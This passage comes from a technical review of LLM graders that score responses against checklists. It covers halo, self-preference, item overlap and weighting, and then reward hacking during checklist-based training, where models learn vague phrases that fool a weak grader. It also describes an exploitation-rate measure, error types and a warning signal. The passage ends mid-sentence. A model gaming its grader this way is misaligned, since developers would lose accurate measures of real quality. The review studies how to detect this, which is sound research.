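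The models' average halo was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. For comparison, Sunkavalli calculated halo for trained people who had graded two sets of American school essays. Their halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other. The models appeared to have more halo than the human average of 0.15, by a margin that just passed the threshold fixed in advance.

That comparison mixed two languages and two scoring guides. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the models grade the American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted everyone's marks together. The direction reversed:

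| Essays | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human marks hadn't changed, but their estimated halo was much higher than when Sunkavalli had fitted them alone. With 11 models and two people fitted together, the estimate of an essay's quality probably reflects mostly the models' marks, so a human rater who disagrees with them about the whole essay appears to show halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that a clear failure of the original hypothesis might not have prompted the second check.

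Grading each competency in a separate call reduced halo for five of six cheaper models, in a test Sunkavalli added after the main study. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on 125 Brazilian essays. Some halo remained, as one would expect, because a grader still reads the whole essay in every call and can form a general impression.

Graders in joint mode can distinguish between criteria to some degree. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two model graders distinguished four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did, while crowd workers gave nearly the same rating on all four. But the models grouped the criteria differently from the experts, and the paper's measure, unlike Sunkavalli's, does not control for real differences in quality.

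### Does separate grading give better verdicts?

Rao and Callison-Burch found little overall difference in accuracy between separate and joint grading, although less halo and interference should make separate grading more accurate. They compared both with human labels on nine datasets. RiceChem (chemistry answers) and HealthBench use yes/no items, and the other seven mostly use ratings. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from separate to joint grading. It includes the two checklist datasets and the three where at least one change was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons.

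| Dataset | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | -0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| ELLIPSE, learner essays | +5.9 | +6.1 | -1.5 |
| HelpSteer2, assistant replies | 0.0 | -4.5 | +2.5 |
| LFQA, long answers | -5.3 | -1.4 | +2.6 |

Only four of the 27 changes were significant: the two gains on ELLIPSE, Luna's loss on LFQA and Gemini's loss on HelpSteer2. After correction, the ELLIPSE gains remained clearly significant, and Luna's loss remained significant in one of two tests.

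All three graders had been too harsh on ELLIPSE, and joint grading made Luna and Gemini less so. The gains there therefore don't mean that the graders understood the essays better. Luna's average rating rose from 1.28 levels below the human average to 1.05 below. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion. Even after the improvement, it matched the human rating on only 20% of items.

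Grading yes/no items together did not detectably help or hurt. But the HealthBench test used about two items per reply, far fewer than the benchmark's checklists usually have. RiceChem had about seven per answer, so it is the better test of a typical checklist.

Other evidence favours separate grading. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for graders of instruction following, found separate grading more accurate than joint grading, probably because a grader with many items to check can overlook some. Accuracy also improved when the grader reasoned before giving its verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* also reports that accuracy falls when one call grades several items. Its records of coding work average 49,400 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), whereas the longest text in Rao and Callison-Burch's rating datasets has 1,114 words.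 Checking several requirements at once may be harder in a long record than in a short text. Separate grading also requires the grader to process much more text there, because each call has to include the record again.

An evaluator can test how grading items together affects a particular checklist by grading a labelled sample twice, once with all the items together and once with each item separately. The test should compare individual verdicts as well as average accuracy.

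### Graders that favour their own responses

Grading items separately does not stop a grader from favouring its own work. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models write responses and grade one another's. They used items that a program can check, to avoid disputes about what counts as a good response. Some items came from IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Others were 5,685 software tests from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and the grader had to judge whether a program would pass each test.

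Their measure uses $F$, the probability from the previous section that a grader says "yes" to an unmet item:

$$R = \frac{F_{\text{own}}}{F_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

The denominator is the average over models from other families. A grader that gives false credit on 10% of unmet items in other models' responses and 15% in its own has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio prevents general leniency from counting as self-preference.

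On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, eight were significantly above 1. Pombal and colleagues also took a majority vote of five large models and calculated the same ratio for the credit this panel wrongly gave each member.

| Model | IFEval: own verdicts | IFEval: panel | LiveCodeBench: own verdicts | LiveCodeBench: panel |
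|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 should be read with caution. GPT-5 graded 97% of the LiveCodeBench items correctly and gave other models very little false credit, so even a modest rate of false credit on its own programs produces a large ratio. Its mistakes are also harder to spot than a weaker model's, and the panel, in which GPT-5 has one vote of five, gave it four times as much false credit as it gave unrelated models. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues compared responses that all 12 graders found about equally hard. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and zero in the easiest.

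But that check can't rule out a blind spot specific to GPT-5. A model that misunderstands a problem may write a faulty program and then repeat the mistake when grading it. This looks like favouritism and inflates the score just as much. Some evidence suggests that recognition plays a part. Among nine open models, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 1.88 for programs the grader identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

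Among the nine open models on IFEval, self-preference was much weaker in all three checklist modes than when graders compared two responses directly, but grading items separately gave slightly more self-preference than grading them together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a grader to explain away its own failure. The panel helped more than changing the mode. It significantly reduced self-preference for four of its five members on LiveCodeBench, though none of its reductions on IFEval was significant. Its members often make the same errors, as did the graders Jain and colleagues tested.

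Programs cannot check HealthBench items, so the reference was a panel of five models. After correction for each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Five of the 12 graders underrated themselves. Self-preference was stronger on penalty items than on positive ones, and stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that graders ranked their own answers higher than outside graders ranked the same answers, and that this bias was no weaker without a checklist. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it.

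Choosing a different model from the same developer is not enough either. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio for programs by GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, was 11.9.

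## Overlapping items and unequal weights

A checklist can credit the same merit more than once, even when every verdict is correct. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that compares two responses about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. The other is less informative but scores higher because it makes a recommendation, which three overlapping items credit.

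Suppose a checklist has one item for the benefits, one for the drawbacks and three overlapping items for the recommendation, each worth a point. A response that covers the benefits and drawbacks but makes no recommendation scores 2/5, or 0.40, while one with only a recommendation scores 0.60. If a single item covered the recommendation, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.33. The overlap unintentionally gives the recommendation a weight of 3.

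An item's weight can also matter less than it seems. If every response meets an item, the item adds the same points to all of them and can't change their ranking, whatever its weight. This is common when one model answers the same prompt several times. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found that 52% to 81% of items got the same verdict on every response in a group, depending on the model and the dataset.

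### Effective items and reliability

Correlations between items give a rough measure of overlap. Suppose $k$ items have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)r\right]$$

The average of $n$ independent items would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent items:

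$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability figure, uses the same quantities:

$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Alpha estimates how strongly the total score would correlate with the total from a different set of similar items. Test developers usually want a high alpha, often at least 0.8.

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) provides data for both formulas. Three AI research agents each attempted 70 management consulting tasks. A former consultant marked each of the 210 responses from 0 to 3 on five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. The arithmetic is the same for these scaled marks as for yes/no items. The correlations between criteria range from 0.45 to 0.74 and average 0.598, so the five criteria are equivalent to $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.598)$, or about 1.5,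 independent ones. Alpha is 0.88, which most test developers would consider good.

The next table shows how the two figures change with the average correlation when there are five items.

| Average correlation | Effective items | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Five copies of the same item would have a perfect alpha, so a high alpha can be a sign of redundancy. Adding items doesn't help much. If the correlation between items is 0.6, going from five items to ten raises alpha from 0.88 to 0.94 but raises the effective number of items only from 1.5 to 1.6. However many items are added, the effective number can't exceed $1/0.6$, or about 1.7.

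Variance that the items share counts as signal in alpha but as repetition in the effective number. The right interpretation depends on why the items correlate, which the formulas can't show.

Asthana and colleagues think their five criteria reflect two or three underlying qualities, but they have not yet run a factor analysis to check. In their correlation matrix, the largest component accounts for about 68% of the variance and the next for about 13%, which looks more like one dominant quality than two or three.

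### Why items correlate

Two items may correlate because their requirements are nearly the same. Overlap is probably not the main reason here, since an experienced consultant reviewed the criteria to remove it before grading began.

Responses that do well on one criterion also tend to do well on the others. Seven responses from one agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored zero on at least one criterion, and all seven scored zero on all five. Complete failures like these raise every correlation in the matrix. Failing one criterion can also cause a response to fail another. If an agent invents its input data, its calculations will be wrong too, which may explain why data integrity and execution have the highest correlation.

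The halo effect is another possible cause, because one expert marked all five criteria on each response. A second expert checked the marks but did not grade the responses independently.

Three checks can help to separate these explanations:

- **Overlapping text.** Try to write a response that meets one item and fails the other. If nobody can do it in either direction, the two items are the same requirement.
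- **Halo.** Have different people grade different items on the same response. One person's general impression can't then affect both marks. If the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the missing 0.20 probably came from the graders. This works less well with AI graders, which may share the same leanings.
- **Real quality.** Put a wrong figure into a good report and leave its layout alone. If the mark for format falls as well, the grader is reacting to the whole report. If correlations persist across graders and the marks respond only to the relevant edits, the responses probably do differ in overall quality.

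Asthana and colleagues argue that correlated criteria are not redundant because they can still change the outcome in particular cases. Their benchmark accepts a response only if its average mark is at least 2.5, none of its marks is zero, and it passes at least 80% of a separate set of yes/no checks. Among the responses that passed enough checks, 12 scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, which was execution in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. The benchmark rejected all 12, and the researchers conclude that it would have accepted them without those three criteria.

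That conclusion goes too far, because the other four marks only had to be 2 or higher. A response with four 2s averages 2.0 and would still fail. But the general point holds. Even a correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variance in one criterion unexplained by the other, so the two can easily differ on a particular response. The unexplained variance is partly real information and partly noise in one expert's marks.

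### Scoring with item response theory

Item response theory, which test developers use for exams, offers another way to study how items relate. It models each item's difficulty and how well the item separates good responses from poor ones. In the version that Yazdani and colleagues use, the probability that response $i$ meets item $j$ is

$$P(v_{ij}=1) = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the quality of the response, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. A response whose quality equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the item.

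Discrimination determines how quickly that chance changes with quality. With $a_j = 3$, a response half a unit above the item's difficulty meets it 93% of the time, and a response half a unit below meets it 7% of the time. With $a_j = 0.5$, the figures are 60% and 40%, so the verdict provides little evidence about quality.

Yazdani and colleagues estimate the quality that best explains a response's whole pattern of verdicts, rather than adding up points. A small network predicts each item's difficulty and discrimination from the item's text and the prompt, so they can score responses with new checklists. They then use the estimated quality as the reward for training a model.

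The method assumes that items are independent given a response's quality. To test this, the researchers took 48 responses to each prompt and looked at every pair of items whose verdicts varied. They estimated each response's quality from the other items, subtracted the predicted probabilities from the two verdicts, and correlated what was left. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on simulated independent verdicts.

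Shared quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between items. Among the pairs of items with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% still looked redundant, compared with 10% to 12% in the simulations. Pairs with the least similar wording looked redundant about as often as simulated pairs. Overlapping text therefore seems to cause some of the dependence, but mainly among items with similar wording.

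This test can't detect halo effects. A good impression of a response raises many of the grader's verdicts on it, and in the model this looks the same as higher quality. But the grader, GPT-5.5, judged each item in a separate call, which should have reduced the effect.

The items were also much less correlated than the consulting criteria, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 across the four datasets. At an average correlation of 0.09, a ten-item checklist has about 5.5 effective items and an alpha of 0.50. One reason for the difference is that responses to a single prompt vary less than responses from three agents to 70 tasks. Yes/no items of very different difficulty also can't correlate strongly, even when they measure the same quality.

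### Does the model improve scores?

The training results are mixed. Responses from Qwen3.5-4B met 75.1% of items on average after training with the new reward, compared with 73.4% after training with ordinary weighted points. The gains were largest on items the model had often missed before training. With two other models, the difference was at most 0.2 percentage points in either direction. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

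They also tested whether the method could predict a hidden verdict from the response's other verdicts. They measured this by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "met" verdict above a randomly chosen "not met" one. The full model scored 79.5%, while the simple average of the other verdicts scored 69.3%. But a version that gave all items the same discrimination scored 79.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from accounting for item difficulty. When they compared responses on a single item, the full model and the simple average both scored 65.8%.

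One advertised benefit of the method is that it separates responses that meet the same number of items. When all items had equal discrimination, it separated 83% of such pairs on medical prompts and 39% on science prompts. When the researchers replaced the normal curve with the similar logistic curve, it separated none. Those distinctions therefore come from the choice of curve, and they are useful only if the better response gets the higher score.

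The method is more clearly useful for saving money. When the researchers judged only the most informative half of the items for each group of responses, the trained model did about as well as one trained on ordinary points with every item judged.

A more basic limitation is that discrimination doesn't measure importance. A thorough, well-written reply about a toddler's fever might contain a dangerous drug dose. If dangerous doses are about as common in otherwise good replies as in bad ones, the dosing item has low discrimination and barely affects the estimate of quality, even though it matters most to the child. Yazdani and colleagues intend their method for checklists whose items reflect one quality, and suggest modelling several qualities where a checklist involves trade-offs.

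### Removing duplicates

Repetition can be informative, so merging similar items to reduce overlap can lose information. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model write items in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They remove an item only if its wording exactly matches an earlier one. They argue that when several roles independently emphasise similar things, their agreement can be a sign of importance, and merging the items would remove that emphasis.

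In their test, accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B fell after a model merged similar checklist items and removed conflicting ones. It dropped from 59.2% to 52.7% on RewardBench-2 and from 56.9% to 43.7% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks that test whether a grader prefers the better response.

The drop may also have occurred because the model merged items badly or removed useful ones. Another possible cause is that a shorter checklist produces more ties, which count as errors on RewardBench-2 and probably on JudgeBench, where random guessing between two responses would get 50%.

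Five roles played by one model also aren't equivalent to five independent authors, because they share the model's knowledge and blind spots. Agreement between RubricBench's two human annotators is better evidence than agreement among such roles, but it was used only to decide which items to include in the checklist, not to give them extra weight.

A fairer test would merge the items but give each merged item the combined weight of the originals. If accuracy recovered, the repetition was a useful signal of importance. If it didn't, the merging probably lost useful detail.

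### Setting weights by comparison

Evaluators can also keep every item and change the weights. The simplest way is to ask a model to weight the whole list at once, but when Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, the effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.8.

One method uses GPT-4.1 to judge which of two checklist items matters more for the prompt, or whether neither does. Each pair is presented in both orders, and a preference counts only if the answer is the same both times. The preferred item's weight should then be a fixed multiple of the other's, such as 2 times.

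These preferences can conflict. GPT-4.1 might put accuracy above completeness, completeness above tone, and tone above accuracy. The researchers therefore collect the desired ratios in a matrix $A$ and calculate the weights $w$ from its principal eigenvector:

$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w$$

These weights reproduce the ratios exactly if the ratios are all compatible, and are a compromise if they aren't. If the conflicts are large, GPT-4.1 repeats the comparisons, given its earlier answers and reasons, and the researchers keep the new answers only if they are more consistent.

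For the checklist about longer hours, suppose that GPT-4.1 rates the benefits and drawbacks above the three recommendation items, and that the higher-rated items get twice the weight. The first two items then weigh 2/7 each and the other three 1/7 each, so the balanced response now wins by 0.57 to 0.43. But if GPT-4.1 rates a recommendation as equal in importance to the benefits and drawbacks, all five weights stay equal and the recommendation still counts three times. The method corrects for overlap only if GPT-4.1 rates the repeated items as less important.

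Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of paired responses, using the same items and verdicts each time. The table shows how often the preferred response scored higher, with ties counting as half. It also includes RRD-WU, an earlier method that gives less weight to items whose verdicts correlate.

| Test set | Equal weights | RRD-WU | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
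| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

The average gain over equal weights is 2.6 percentage points for pairwise comparison and 1.7 for RRD-WU, so correcting for correlation alone achieves much of the improvement. The researchers chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each test set, which may have helped their method. But on the four sets where they varied the ratio, every value they tried from 2 up beat RRD-WU on average. The gains also depend on the grader. With GPT-4.1-mini, they were between 0.5 and 1.6 points on the three sets in the main results.

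Better weights also helped in training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights in the reward, and to 23.5% with weights from pairwise comparison.

Comparing every pair of $k$ items in both orders takes $k(k-1)$ calls, or 90 for ten items and 870 for thirty. The evaluator makes these calls once per prompt, however many responses there are. Yang and colleagues warn that in medicine and other specialist fields, the model may not know enough to judge which items matter.

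RRD-WU gives less weight to an item that correlates with the others, while item response theory tends to give it more influence. RRD-WU's approach is better when the items repeat each other, and item response theory's is better when each item provides separate evidence of the same quality. The studies used different data and outcomes, so their results don't show which situation is more common.

### Adding points or requiring key items

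These methods are all additive or nearly additive, so success on some items can make up for failure on others. This is a danger with the fever checklist from the first section, which gives 5 points for the warning signs, 3 for the child's age and 2 for taking a temperature, and subtracts 4 for a reckless dose. A response that earns all the positive points but recommends a reckless dose still scores 6.

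A conjunctive rule requires a response to satisfy certain items together. Here, a response might keep its ordinary score only if it both names the warning signs and avoids the reckless dose, and score zero if it fails either one.

| Response | Additive score | With the two requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all three items, safe | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets all three items, reckless dose | 0.60 | 0 |
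| Names the warning signs only, safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Age and temperature only, safe | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the additive rule, the reckless reply scores higher than a safe one that names the warning signs, because the points for age and temperature outweigh the penalty. A penalty of more than 5 points would put the reckless reply below the safe one in the third row, and a penalty of more than 10 would put it below even an empty response. Larger weights for important items help in the same way, but only until there are enough minor items to outweigh them.

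Duplicates do less harm under a conjunctive rule if the grader is accurate, since requiring the same thing twice is then no different from requiring it once. But suppose the grader recognises 93% of met items, about the rate for Gemini 3 Flash in the banking study, and its errors are independent. With two required items, a response that meets them all passes 86% of the time, and with five it passes 70% of the time. Because a mistake on any one item fails the whole response, the required items should be few and easy to judge.

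The consulting benchmark has such a rule, which sets a response's main score to zero if any of the five criteria is marked zero. This lowers Claude Opus 4.6's average from 50.2 to 38.5 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 57.2 to 52.6. The average for o3-deep-research hardly changes, from 61.5 to 61.4, because its seven affected responses had zeros on every criterion, so their scores were already close to zero. The ranking stays the same. The rule also did not change which responses the benchmark accepted, since all 57 with a zero had failed another requirement.

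The 10-of-30 threshold in ClinConsensus, the Chinese medical benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, is a looser requirement. The researchers describe it as conjunctive in spirit, but any ten items satisfy it, so a response can still miss the most urgent one. The physicians' answers on which the threshold is based met a median of 9 items, so at least half of those answers would have scored zero.

The 11 models ranked the same with the threshold as they did by the plain share of items met. They met 60.2% of the generic items, such as disclaimers and clear communication, and 38.8% of the items about clinical content. In about half of the cases, a response could have reached the threshold on generic items alone, but only about 1% of the responses that reached it met no item specific to the case.

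## How trained models exploit grading errors

A grading error in an evaluation of a finished model distorts only the score, but if a developer trains a model on checklist scores, the same error also influences what the model later writes.

### Checklist scores as a training reward

Two papers made the case for such training in July 2025. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* took 130,000 requests from real chatbot conversations and had smaller models attempt each one. Qwen2.5-72B then wrote a checklist of the ways a response could fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in training, wrote two responses per request, and the larger model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item, averaging 25 scores for each item. A program also checked items that were exact enough, such as a minimum number of a certain letter. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that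 differed most on at least one item and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring response.

The table compares this with two other sources of preferences. One is Skywork, a reward model that other researchers had trained to predict which responses people prefer. The other is Qwen2.5-72B giving an overall rating without a checklist.

| Benchmark | Before training | Checklist | Skywork | Overall rating |
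|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, lenient scoring | 75.0 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench, all requirements met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 28.8 |

Only checklist training improved results on all five tests, although training with Skywork did better on the two tests of general helpfulness. Under IFEval's strict scoring, the gain from checklist training shrank to 0.1 points, while training with Skywork lowered the score by 4.5 points. Checklist scores were worse than Skywork's at predicting which of two responses people preferred (80.7% against 89.9% on difficult chats), so the grader that agrees best with people isn't always the best one to train on.

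*Rubrics as Rewards* trained on the score itself rather than on preferences. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In relative terms, the trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10. The best results came when the grader read the checklist but gave one overall rating.

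GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well there too. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the smaller gain there is better evidence of real improvement. Part of the advantage came from the reference answers behind the checklists. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%, or 31.7% when the grader was shown a reference answer. A model trained with checklists scored 32.0% when they were written without reference answers and 35.9% when they were written with them.

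In initial experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the trained model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. To prevent this, the researchers added one item to every checklist at the maximum weight. The item required the response to address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

### How a grading error becomes a habit

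Researchers call this reward hacking: the model raises its score without improving the quality that the score stands for. It doesn't require any intention to cheat. The usual training method, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt. If response $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

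Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a parent asks about a toddler's fever, and four responses differ only on the item "Names the warning signs that call for urgent care". One response lists the signs, another only includes the vague advice to "watch for any worrying symptoms", and the other two include nothing on the subject. An accurate grader gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are 1.73 for the first response and -0.58 for each of the others. A lenient grader that also credits the vague advice gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are 1, 1, -1 and -1. Training with the lenient grader encourages the vague advice as strongly as the real list, and encourages the list less than training with the accurate grader would.

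The vague sentence suits almost any medical question, while a correct list has to be different for each illness, so training has many more chances to reinforce the vague sentence. In the next round, more responses contain it, the grader credits them again, and the score keeps rising. Wrongly withholding credit does less lasting harm, because the model gets less reward for a good response but doesn't learn to exploit the grader.

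### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this process in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts with automatically generated checklists. In each subject they ran the training twice with identical settings, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini is the weak grader, and it gave two to four times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B in the comparison described earlier. It is also much cheaper, which is partly why developers use graders like it.

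A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same responses against the same checklists. Since only the grader differs, a gap between the panel's score and the training grader's score must come from differences in their verdicts.

The main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, the researchers saved the model and had it answer 300 test prompts. For each item $j$ with weight $w_j$, let $N_j$ be 1 if the training grader credits the item now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let $U_j$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credit that the whole panel rejects:

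$$E = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j U_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

If the training grader newly credits items worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the panel unanimously rejects only the 3-point item, the rate is 3/10, or 30%. An item that only two of the three panel members reject doesn't count as rejected, so Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound.

| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
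| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, most of the newly earned credit was false. That share can rise because the model finds more ways to exploit the grader, or because it runs out of real improvements and false credit makes up more of what is new. The panel's scores suggest that real improvement did run out. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept rising.

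A separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, halfway through training, then fell to 0.277, still above its starting score. It lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper says 25%, which doesn't match its own figures). The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

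Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their panel scores were higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The reference is a panel of models, which may share some mistakes with the training graders. To check it, the researchers compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The panel members had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel members' range. The expert labels therefore give little reason to trust the panel when it overrules GPT-OSS-120B, and some of the 15% to 28% may be ordinary disagreement between equally good graders. The rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain this way, because the graders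 stayed the same while the rate changed.

Each setting also had only one training run, so the confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited an item that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the item and the graders' explanations and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong, without mentioning the medical or scientific content. Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the sentences into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented.

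| Error | Share | Item | Reply that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound item | 36.0% | Tells the parent to offer fluids often and to check for wet nappies | "Offer small drinks often." |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | States that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care | "Young babies can become ill quickly, so take any fever seriously." |
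| Loose matching | 29.4% | Says that the dose of paracetamol depends on the child's weight | "Always use medicines safely and read the label." |

In nearly all the errors on compound items, the reply met one requirement and missed another. In the rest, the reply gave too short a list, such as two examples where the item required three. These errors occurred even though the grading prompt included a clear instruction to answer "met" only if every part was met. Splitting the items might prevent them, but it would not affect the other two kinds of error.

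In about half of the cases of unstated content, the grader inferred the claim from context. In the other half, the reply made the main claim but left out a reason or qualification that the checklist item required. Most of the loose matches were replies that were on the right topic but never made the specific point.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checking items rather than the weaknesses of one model. Two graders are weak evidence for that, especially since OpenAI made both. Models also sorted the errors into types, and types this broad could hide differences between the graders.

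### A warning signal without a second grader

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the trained model's own probabilities. This signal, the self-internalization gap, compares how the model normally answers with how it answers when it can see the checklist.

At each checkpoint, the model receives 300 prompts with the checklist included and writes ten responses to each. The researchers then calculate how probable each response is for the same model with the checklist in view, and how probable it is without it. Let $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ be the average log-probabilities per token. The gap is the average over all responses of

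$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

If the typical token has a probability of 0.60 with the checklist and 0.45 without it, $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.45/0.60)$, or -0.29. If training raises the probability without the checklist to 0.54, $\Delta$ rises to -0.11. As $\Delta$ gets closer to zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when given the checklist.

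The answers a model writes with the checklist in view make a good target for the answers it writes without it. In the medical weak-grader run, the panel scored the model between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint when the model could see the checklist, about twice its best score without the checklist. Real learning brings the model's ordinary answers closer to this target, but tricks that only fool the training grader may not, so the gap can stop closing even while the training score rises.

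In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training grader's score was highest at or near the end of each run, so it gave no indication that training should stop.

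Longer responses don't explain why the gap stalled with the weak grader but kept closing with the strong one. The medical responses grew longer with both graders, to 4.1 times their original length with the weak one and 2.8 times with the strong one.

The benefit was small in these runs. Across three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while stopping where the training score peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81. The signal also depends on the checklist that defines the target, so it can't detect faults the checklist leaves out.

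### Planting biases in a grader

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows in advance which of a grader's biases the model will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding biases of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two graders. One scores the response against the checklist, and the other looks only for a planted feature. The reward is

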